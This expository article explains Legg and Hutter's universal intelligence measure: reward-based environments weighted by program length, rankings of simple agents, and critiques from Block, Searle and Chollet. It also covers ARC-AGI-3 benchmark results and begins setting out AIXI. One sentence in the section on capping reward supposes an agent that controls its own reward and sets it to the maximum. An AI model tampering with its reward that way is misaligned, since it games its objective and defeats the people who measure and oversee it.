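# Legg–Hutter universal intelligence as a goal-independent definition of intelligence

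## Agents, rewards and program length

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence that computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in full in December 2007. It applies to any agent, meaning anything that receives signals from its surroundings and responds with actions. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is the sum of the rewards it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The definition includes no particular goal, but whether that makes it independent of goals in any interesting sense depends on how its parts work. Two of those parts need explaining first: the exchange of signals between an agent and its environment, and the use of program length to measure simplicity.

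### The problem and the informal definition

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) aims to place humans, dogs, flies, robots and prediction algorithms on one scale of intelligence, although their senses, bodies and purposes may have almost nothing in common. Human intelligence tests are unsuitable for this. Some of their tasks, such as remembering digits or doing sums, are trivial for a machine. An IQ score also ranks a person against a population, which makes little sense for machines, because one may outperform another by orders of magnitude and next year's machines will shift the whole distribution.

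Legg and Hutter started from existing definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 70-odd of them from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Many treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an environment, tie it to success at some objective, and stress adapting to new circumstances. Few name the objective. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, for instance, defined intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". Legg and Hutter drew on these common features for their informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

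The survey supports this less strongly than its size suggests. The argument in *Universal Intelligence* starts from ten definitions that Legg and Hutter themselves think already share a perspective. Other definitions in the survey differ. Lewis Terman, who produced the Stanford-Binet test, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon counted knowledge possessed as part of it. Legg and Hutter reply that abstract thought, planning and knowledge matter because they help an agent succeed. Their definition measures the effect of such capacities and leaves open which ones an agent has. That is a reasonable choice, but their argument gives little reason to change the view that intelligence lies in how a system works, whatever it achieves.

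The mathematics also predates the survey. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, April 2000) described AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, and a ranking of agents by intelligence in which AIXI comes first. Hutter had developed the theory into a book by 2005. The Legg–Hutter score derives from that ranking. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) sketched the score in two pages, and *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) described it in eight. The long 2007 paper is the standard statement. The latest full exposition of the surrounding theory is a 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024).

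### The interaction loop

A mathematical version of the informal definition needs an agent, an environment and a goal. The agent and environment only have to exchange signals, but the goal is harder to define because the agent must find out what its goal is. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would exclude agents that don't understand language, such as dogs. Legg and Hutter instead use rewards, as animal trainers do. The environment sends the agent a number, the reward signal, that indicates how good the current situation is, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. In a narrow sense every agent then has the same goal, just as a dog in training may only be after treats. In a broader sense the goal varies, since one environment may reward winning a game and another solving a puzzle. Researchers in reinforcement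 learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, were already using this framework.

The agent and the environment interact in cycles. The environment sends an observation o₁ and a reward r₁, the agent takes an action a₁, the environment sends o₂ and r₂, and so on. This produces a history, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, in which every reward is a fraction between 0 and 1.

Formally, an agent is a policy, π, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every possible history. For example, π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes action a₃ after the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂. Anything can carry out the rule, including a program, a function that no computer can evaluate, or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

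An environment, μ, is likewise a rule, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history. People would ordinarily separate the dynamics, which determine what the agent observes, from the reward function, which determines the reward for each history. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, outside the environment, to interpret events and reward the agent. They include it in the environment because that is simpler.

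Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins the game looks like this:

| Guess | 0 heads (probability ¼) | 1 head (probability ½) | 2 heads (probability ¼) | Average reward per round |
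|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0.25 |
| 1 | $0 | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0 | $0 | $1 | $0.25 |

With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, 2 is the better guess. A player who doesn't know the bias can keep a tally and switch guesses when the evidence is strong enough. The definition is meant to capture this sort of learning.

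Suppose the player instead earns the dollar for a wrong guess. The dynamics stay the same, but the reward function has changed, so this is a new environment with a different task. Guessing 0 or 2 now earns 75 cents a round on average, and always guessing 1, which was the best policy before, is now the worst.

### Adding up reward over time

Comparing two agents in one environment requires a single score for each, and the running total of reward doesn't settle which is better. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle and sticks with it. A second agent explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at around cycle 640 and stays ahead after that. Which agent is more successful depends on how much weight later rewards get.

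The usual remedy is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then

V = (1/Γ) · E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Here E is the average over all histories that π and μ could produce together, weighted by probability, and Γ is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away.

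An agent that maximises this sum looks only about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 20 steps in this case. For any such horizon there are tasks that need a longer one; five moves of foresight are enough for tic-tac-toe and too few for chess. Somebody also has to choose γ, and each choice would produce a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter considered discounting by 1/i² instead, under which an agent looks further ahead the older it gets, roughly as people do. They settled on something simpler. They drop the discount and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Value becomes the plain expected sum:

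V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The Two Coins Game as they describe it breaks this rule, since it pays up to a dollar a round for ever, but it can be rescaled. If a correct guess in round k pays 2⁻ᵏ, the total stays within 1, and always guessing 1 has a value of exactly ½ when the coins are fair. All the rounds after the tenth are together worth less than a thousandth, so an agent that needs ten rounds to learn that the coins are biased gains almost nothing from learning it. If instead each of the first thousand rounds offers 0.001 and later ones offer nothing, an agent that spends ten rounds learning gives up at most a hundredth of the total. Both versions satisfy the cap, but patience is worth much more in the second. The trade-off between early and late reward is therefore set by the environments, which include every schedule a computer can produce, and by the weights on those environments,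 rather than by a parameter.

One objection is that the real universe has no such limit on reward. Legg and Hutter answer that rewards don't come from the universe itself. Reward is an interpretation of what happens, just as pain is an interpretation of touching a hot stove, and the limit applies to whatever does the interpreting. This answer seems right, though incomplete. They could have moved reward inside the agent, where pain is, but an agent in full control of its own reward could set it to the maximum, and the framework would then measure nothing.

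### Measuring simplicity by program length

Legg and Hutter take a "wide range" of environments to mean all those that satisfy the cap and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter instead give more weight to simpler environments. They take their measure of simplicity from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s.

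The theory rests on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's minimal model of computation from 1936. A head moves along an endless tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that every serious attempt to define a fixed procedure has led to the same class of computable tasks. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine from a coded description of it. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be a universal machine, and the coded description would be its program.

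Choose one universal machine, U, as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists entirely of 9s, so a one-line loop can print it. The other is random, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain the digits themselves. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it fits a vast number of strings, so it doesn't identify this one. The digits of pi also look patternless, but a short program can generate them indefinitely.

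Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, show this by counting. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string. So among strings 1,000 bits long, fewer than one in a thousand has a program shorter than 990 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity is defined for strings, so Legg and Hutter number the computable environments μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and take the complexity of μᵢ to be that of the number i in binary. Roughly, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment's rules. An environment can therefore behave randomly and still be simple. For example, the rule that a coin lands heads half the time takes very few bits to specify, even though no short program prints a long record of the tosses.

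All this depends on the choice of U. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines there is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every string x

The proof uses the fact that the first machine is universal, so some program lets it run programs written for the second, much as a compiler lets a computer run code in another language. Given this translator followed by the second machine's shortest program for x, the first machine prints x. Its own shortest program for x can therefore be longer by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. Swapping the machines gives the other half of the inequality. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory is about how complexity grows as strings get longer, and that saying one particular string has complexity b means little. The theorem also sets no upper limit on C. Rathmanner and Hutter note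 that for any string, however intricate, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1.

K also has the awkward property that no program can compute it. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, shortest first, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The counting argument guarantees that such a string exists. But the second program needs only the routine for K, a loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. If the whole program is shorter than a million bits, it prints a string that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. If the routine for K is too long for that, a higher threshold produces the same contradiction, because each extra bit in the number doubles the threshold but barely lengthens the program. The argument is related to Berry's paradox about "the least natural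 number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", a phrase that itself describes the number in thirteen words.

A program can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest that has printed x so far. The estimate falls until it reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and may yet print x. Grünwald and Vitányi quote a summary by the statisticians Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover: "You know, but you do not know you know". The Legg–Hutter score depends on K, so no program can calculate it exactly either.

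### From lengths to weights

Legg and Hutter give an environment μ of complexity K(μ) the weight 2^(−K(μ)). An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 11 has half that. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, allows that any decreasing function of K would express a preference for simplicity. Halving is the natural choice because each bit of a program has two possible values. If the reference machine reads a stream of fair coin tosses in place of a program, the chance that the stream begins with a particular 10-bit program is 1/1,024. An 11-bit program needs one more toss to match, which halves the chance.

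The weights have a finite sum if no program is the beginning of another. Programs that meet this condition are called prefix programs, or self-delimiting programs, and the machine can tell where each one ends without an end marker. If every string of bits counted as a program, there would be two of length 1 with weight ½ each, four of length 2 with weight ¼ each, and so on. Every length would contribute 1, and the sum would be infinite. Chaitin recalls in *Algorithmic information theory: Some recollections* that Solomonoff ran into this problem with an early sum over programs. Leonid Levin, Péter Gács and Chaitin solved it in the mid-1970s by admitting only prefix programs.

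The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix set. Their weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which add up to exactly 1. No prefix set can exceed that total, a result known as Kraft's inequality. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) proves it using the same coin tosses. An endless sequence of tosses can begin with at most one program from the set, because if it began with two, the shorter would be the beginning of the longer. The programs therefore correspond to mutually exclusive events, whose probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Different environments have different shortest programs, so their weights obey the same limit. No value exceeds 1 either, so the weighted sum over infinitely many environments is always between 0 and 1.

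## How Legg and Hutter define intelligence

Multiplying each environment's weight by the agent's value there, and adding up the results, gives the Legg–Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

The sum runs over E, the set of all computable environments that satisfy the cap on total reward.

### From the informal definition to the formula

Legg and Hutter intend the formula to match their informal definition piece by piece. The agent is π, and its ability to achieve goals in an environment μ is V(μ, π), the total reward it can expect there. The sum over E covers the "wide range of environments". The formula has no separate symbol for goals because each environment already contains a reward function. Summing over environments therefore also sums over every goal that such rewards can express.

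The weight 2^(−K(μ)) has no counterpart in the informal definition. Many other weights would also keep the sum finite, but Legg and Hutter chose this one to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone could accept the informal definition and still want different weights, so this choice needs its own defence.

The definition also deliberately ignores an agent's internal workings. It treats an agent only as a rule that links histories to actions, so two agents that always act alike get the same score. The formula deliberately has no term for computing time, memory or built-in knowledge. The best-known objections to the definition are based on these omissions.

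Legg and Hutter wanted E to be as large as possible, but the set of all probabilistic environments is too large. It contains more environments than there are finite descriptions, so most of them have no program, and therefore no complexity and no weight. For example, if a coin's probability of landing heads is a number whose digits no program can generate, no computer could simulate the coin exactly, so no computer could test an agent on it. Most environments without a program would also have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.

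The restriction to computable environments is mild. The environments can still be arbitrarily complex, and Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics is uncomputable. Quantum computers solve some problems faster than ordinary ones, but they can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute given enough time. If physicists discovered an uncomputable process, researchers could rebuild the definition on a stronger model of computation. Even the present version would still cover close approximations to almost everything that physicists have observed.

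### A case with three environments

Suppose E contained only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. A specialist agent is perfect in C but nearly useless in A and B, while a generalist does well in A and B but poorly in C.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Specialist's value | Weight × value | Generalist's value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
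| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Score | | | | 0.069 | | 0.278 |

The generalist scores four times as high as the specialist. With equal weights, the generalist would average 0.5 and the specialist 0.4. The specialist's perfect performance in C adds only 0.031 to its score, and the generalist could gain the same amount by raising its value in A from 0.8 to 0.925. If A had the 5-bit program and C the 2-bit one, the same two agents would score 0.125 for the generalist and 0.266 for the specialist.

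Each weight is also the probability that random coin tosses produce the environment's program, so the score equals the agent's average reward when coin tosses choose the environment. In this example, the tosses match none of the three programs with probability 19/32, and the agent then gets no reward. Even an agent that was perfect in all three environments would score only 13/32, or about 0.41. A score therefore means little without comparison to other agents' scores or the highest possible score.

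### Ranking simple agents

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to a series of simple agents to see whether it ranks them sensibly. The lowest-ranked agent picks every action at random. It collects some reward, because some environments give high reward whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the most obvious pattern. Legg and Hutter consider it the least intelligent agent that isn't trying to fail.

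Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very high value in chess. But the rules of chess take a fairly long program to specify, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Its overall score is therefore very low. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would need its engineers. They were content with the low score. Legg told the journalist Cyril Fievet that human intelligence is one case of the more general thing they were defining (Fievet 2005, *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*).

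The third agent, a table learner, is a simple learning program. For each observation and each action, it records the average reward that followed. When an observation recurs, it takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some structure that this agent can use, so it should score higher than the random agent. They also place it above Deep Blue, which would miss regularities that the table learner easily learns.

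In the alternation environment, the agent can go up or down and observes only its reward. In cycle k it earns 2⁻ᵏ if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise, so the best policy is to alternate. The table learner can't discover this because it keeps records of single actions, while the reward depends on pairs of consecutive actions. An agent that bases its records on the last two steps can learn to alternate, and Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

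In the slide environment, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ/16. Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides down, whatever it does, and receives 2⁻ᵏ. Climbing and then sliding gives eight times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward prefers to rest, however much it remembers. Legg and Hutter's last simple agent keeps the two-step memory but chooses actions by the sum of the next two rewards it expects. It learns to climb, and they rank it above the others.

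This order is plausible, but Legg and Hutter don't prove it. Their reasons hold "in general" or for "almost all" environments, which isn't enough when environments are weighted so unequally. A single exception with a 2-bit program counts as much as 256 environments with 10-bit programs.

Exceptions are also easy to find. In the alternation environment, which Legg and Hutter use to show the table learner's limits, the table learner can do worse than the random agent, which they rank below it. Once it has been rewarded for switching from down to up, it attributes the reward to the action up and mostly repeats that action, which brings no reward. If it starts by treating all actions as equal and breaks ties at random, its expected total reward is about 0.09, out of a possible 0.25. The random agent switches half the time, so its expected total is 0.125.

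The two-step agent can also do worse than the table learner. Legg and Hutter argue that it can adapt to any regularity that the table learner can, which is true given enough time, but it may adapt more slowly. Suppose that going up always gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ and going down never gives any. The two-step agent has to compare at least four averages, one for each pair of actions, while the table learner compares only two. It therefore takes longer to settle on going up and misses more of the early rewards, which are the largest. This environment looks even simpler than alternation, so its weight may well be greater. Proving the ranking would require showing that the two-step agent's weighted gains elsewhere exceed losses like this one. It would also require a fuller description of the agent. If the agent's table lists past rewards exactly, as Legg and Hutter's wording suggests, it will hardly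 ever recognise a situation in the alternation environment, because 2⁻ᵏ never takes the same value twice.

No agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, so comparing agents requires adding up their scores across environments. If two agents behave differently, there is a first history after which one is more likely than the other to take some action. Some environment in E produces that history and then rewards only that action. Another produces the same history and then rewards only an action the other agent is more likely to take. Every ranking therefore involves a trade-off between environments, and the weights determine which agent ranks higher.

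| Ranking | Legg and Hutter's reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Table learner above random agent | It can use some structure in almost every environment | Argued |
| Table learner above Deep Blue | Deep Blue misses trivial regularities | Argued |
| Two-step memory above table learner | It can adapt to everything the table learner can, and more | Argued |
| Two-step planning above two-step memory | It comes closer to maximising total reward | Argued |
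| No agent above AIXI | AIXI maximises the score by construction | Proved |

Deep Blue's position is especially uncertain because it is not a complete agent under the definition. A policy needs an action for every history in every environment, and Deep Blue produces only chess moves. Its score outside chess would depend on how someone translated those moves into other actions, such as going up or down, resting or climbing. Legg and Hutter don't compare it directly with the random agent.

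Legg and Hutter acknowledge that for more complicated agents it is usually hard to establish which scores higher. They don't know where humans would rank, and suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes other ways to compare the same kind of agents, expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting general properties of the score, because a theorem would have to either depend on the particular choices in the formula, which seems unlikely, or hold regardless of them, which would make it weak. This prediction is unproven, but it fits the difficulty of proving even that a table learner outranks a random agent.

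### Lookup tables and the Chinese room

The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 to judging intelligence by behaviour. He imagined a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table and so passes the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. Such a machine would be impossible to build, because even with only ten possible observations per cycle, a table for 100 cycles would need about 10¹⁰⁰ rows, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the table is finite and logically possible, and the machine seems to have no intelligence at all.

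The objection applies in full to the Legg–Hutter score, because a finite table can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible value. Environments with very long programs have little combined weight, so a finite number of environments account for nearly all of the score. Total reward in each environment is capped, so the best agent gets nearly all of its expected reward within some finite number of cycles. Each cycle has finitely many possible observations and rewards, so there are finitely many histories of that length. A table that lists the best agent's action for each history therefore scores almost as high as that agent.

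Legg and Hutter don't care whether a machine with a very high score uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, because either way it can solve a huge range of problems. They call their approach "unabashedly functional".

Legg and Hutter give much the same answer to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. The replies may be perfect even though the person understands none of them. Legg and Hutter argue that if understanding affects performance in some environment, the score already reflects it, because the score covers performance in every computable environment. If understanding has no such effect, it makes no difference to someone who wants a powerful and flexible machine. They treat consciousness, emotion and creativity the same way, and expect creativity,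 at least, to improve performance.

These answers are consistent, and they are enough for anyone who wants to know what a machine could do, but they are weaker as an account of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. If a chess champion turned out to be copying moves from a complete book of chess, most people would admire whoever wrote the book instead. Some computer scientists have tried to include this intuition in a definition. According to Legg and Hutter, David Dowe proposed that a machine taking the Turing test should also have a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude Block's table. The Legg–Hutter formula could have included a similar condition, but it accounts only for the complexity of environments and not that of agents.

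### Limited resources

Several definitions of intelligence include a limit on resources, which would also exclude the giant table. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, described it as behaving appropriately within limits of speed and complexity.

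Legg and Hutter consider such conditions either superfluous or wrong. If limited resources are unavoidable, every real agent has to cope with them and the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computation, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

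Legg and Hutter describe finding algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence itself.

The claim that a resource condition is superfluous is not quite right, because the formula removes one of the most important limits that real agents face. The agent and the environment take turns, and nothing happens in the environment while the agent computes its next action. An agent that needs a century for each action gets the same score as one that takes a second, provided they choose the same actions. In a world that kept changing while it computed, the slower agent would fail at nearly everything. The rat example is a better argument, but only against dividing achievement by resources, which Wang's definition doesn't require. Wang makes scarcity part of the situation in which an agent has to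 adapt, and a rat and a human could do equally well under that condition.

Legg and Hutter's point about a future kind of computation is stronger. Their definition would remain the same if computers became a billion times faster, whereas a definition with a fixed limit on computation would need revision. They made the same criticism of a test by the mathematician Warren Smith, which admits only problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows moderately with the size of the problem. They argued that an agent that could also solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent, but that Smith's test would not detect the difference.

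### Skill and how a system acquires it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that success at a task reveals little unless one knows how the system became good at it. He wrote that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and returns the action recorded there. With enough data it could master any video game, since developers can generate as many game situations as they need. More data would make it better at the game but no better at dealing with situations unlike the stored ones.

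According to Chollet, people tend to miss this because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with general abilities that also work elsewhere. A chess program needs no such abilities, and its skill reflects the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it rather than any of its own.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some detail, the formula is

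intelligence = average over tasks of [ task value × skill × expected value of G / (P + E) ]

P stands for priors, the fraction of the task's solution that the system contains before training. E stands for experience, the relevant new information the system takes in during training, measured on the same scale. G is generalisation difficulty, the fraction of the solution left unspecified by the system's initial state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. All three depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so Chollet's measure has the same mathematical basis as the Legg–Hutter score.

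Suppose two systems go through the same training for a task with G = 0.6 and reach the same skill. Both start with a tenth of the solution, so P = 0.1. The quick learner needs an E of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The slow learner needs many repetitions of the same lessons, and Chollet counts every repetition from which it is still learning. That might raise its E to 0.9 and lower its ratio to 0.6/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.6. The quick learner's contribution from this task is then two and a half times as large.

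The Legg–Hutter score also favours quick learners, which Legg and Hutter call "data efficient", because an agent that learns sooner collects more reward. Legg and Hutter ask whether a child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult, and conclude that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience and not of intelligence. But their score gives full credit for knowledge that an agent has from the start, since an agent that can deal with a hard problem immediately earns reward from the first cycle. On this point, Chollet's definition matches their stated view better than their own formula does.

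Chollet's definition also has an odd consequence. If a system contains a complete solution to a task from the start, G is practically zero, and so is the task's contribution to the system's intelligence. A machine that had mastered every science and trade from the start would therefore have almost no intelligence in Chollet's sense. Legg and Hutter would rate it very highly, and so, probably, would anyone who had to compete with it. Their definition measures what a system can achieve, while Chollet's measures how efficiently it learns to achieve it.

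Chollet also rejects the aim of a universal scale. Chollet's formula includes an explicit choice of tasks and of the value of each one, and Chollet argues that these choices should reflect human concerns. Human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one, and they can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions. Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is both legitimate and necessary. Legg and Hutter consider it a strength that their definition avoids one. They weight tasks by program length instead of human values, but this also favours some tasks over others.

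Other writers have accepted only part of Chollet's view. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) is more critical, objecting that defining intelligence purely as learning efficiency assumes too much about prior knowledge and computing resources, and that the same learner can be efficient at one stage and inefficient at another. Chollet partly anticipates the last point by comparing systems only at a fixed level of skill. The point about computing is fair, since Chollet leaves computation, time and energy out of his main formula and only suggests that others could add them, but it applies equally to Legg and Hutter.

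Chollet still holds the 2019 view. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, quotes the same definition on its website and describes artificial general intelligence as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces the foundation's latest benchmark, a set of small games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and even the aim by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls this the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the series.

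In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That result used the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games. With a different connection, called a "provider adapter", the same model scored 99.9%, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. In December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. By this measure, the best systems now learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the model with standard software and the model with an adapter are two different agents, because an agent is whatever chooses the actions, including all the software around the model.

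Counting actions covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it measures experience within a game but not what the system learned beforehand. The foundation tries to control for prior learning by keeping its test games private and unlike existing ones. Earlier versions show how hard this is. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that training had familiarised Google's Gemini 3 with the older puzzles. The model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard colour code, although the prompt neither mentioned the code nor named the benchmark. Counting actions also leaves out computation, because a model can reason for any length of time between moves, as in Legg and Hutter's framework. The foundation deals with this separately by plotting scores against cost per task on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

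### A definition and not a test

Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could act on, and criticised earlier ones because nobody could use them for measurement. Legg and Hutter deliberately separate defining intelligence from testing for it. They offer a definition and describe the development of tests as the next major task for research. No program can calculate a system's score under their definition exactly, so a test can only estimate it from a finite sample of environments.

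Legg and Hutter defend this with a comparison to randomness. In the standard definition by the mathematician Per Martin-Löf, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many common ones, and a sequence that passes may still have a pattern that the tests missed. If someone instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, it would be possible to construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and the definition would count it as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible and then look for better tests.

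The same danger exists for intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined it in 1923 as what intelligence tests measure. By that standard, a collection of programs for completing number sequences and matching shapes could qualify as intelligent, though it could do nothing else. Chollet's work doesn't really contradict Legg and Hutter. No program can calculate Chollet's formula exactly either, and the ARC benchmarks are attempts to approximate it.

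The comparison with randomness is a better argument for separating definition from test than for this particular definition. Mathematicians trust Martin-Löf's definition of random sequences as those without regularities partly because a different idea picks out exactly the same sequences, those that no program can compress significantly. Wang, Chollet, and Legg and Hutter also started from different ideas, about scarce resources, efficient learning and success across environments, but their definitions pick out different systems as intelligent.

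## AIXI, the agent with the highest score

No agent scores higher than AIXI, and this is the only one of Legg and Hutter's rankings of particular agents that has a proof. AIXI combines every environment in the class into one forecast, uses it to predict where each course of action would lead, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The proof is short because the agent and the score come from the same formula. Much of the later research is about how much AIXI's top ranking matters.

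### One forecast from all environments

A newly started agent doesn't know which environment it is in. AIXI treats every environment μ in the class as a hypothesis with a starting weight w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), which is also the environment's weight in the Legg–Hutter score. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted average of them all:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁) = Σ w(μ) · μ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁)

Each e is a percept, the observation and reward from one cycle. The formula gives the probability of these percepts if the agent takes these actions.

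The weights change after every cycle. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, set out the rule, which is Bayes's rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

new weight of μ = old weight of μ × (probability of the latest percept under μ) / (its probability under ξ)

Take the Two Coins Game with only two hypotheses. Either both coins are fair, which takes a 3-bit program, or each lands heads 80% of the time, which takes 5 bits. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% after scaling them to add up to 1. If every round so far has shown two heads, the forecast develops like this:

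| Rounds seen | Weight of "fair" | Weight of "biased" | Forecast for 1 head | Forecast for 2 heads | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 2 |

After two rounds, the agent should switch its guess from 1 to 2. The starting weights determine how much evidence is enough, so the agent needs no separate rule for that.

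AIXI does the same with infinitely many hypotheses. It learns fast if the true environment is simple. Meulemans and colleagues cite a bound on its total prediction error over the whole interaction. The bound is proportional to the logarithm of 1/w(μ), and therefore to the length of the true environment's shortest program. It covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.

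### Planning over all futures

In the coin game, the agent's guesses don't affect the coins, so a good forecast is all it needs. Usually an action also affects what happens later, and the agent has to plan. Let h be the history so far, and let Q(h, a) be the total future reward that AIXI can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · (r + max Q(hae, a′))

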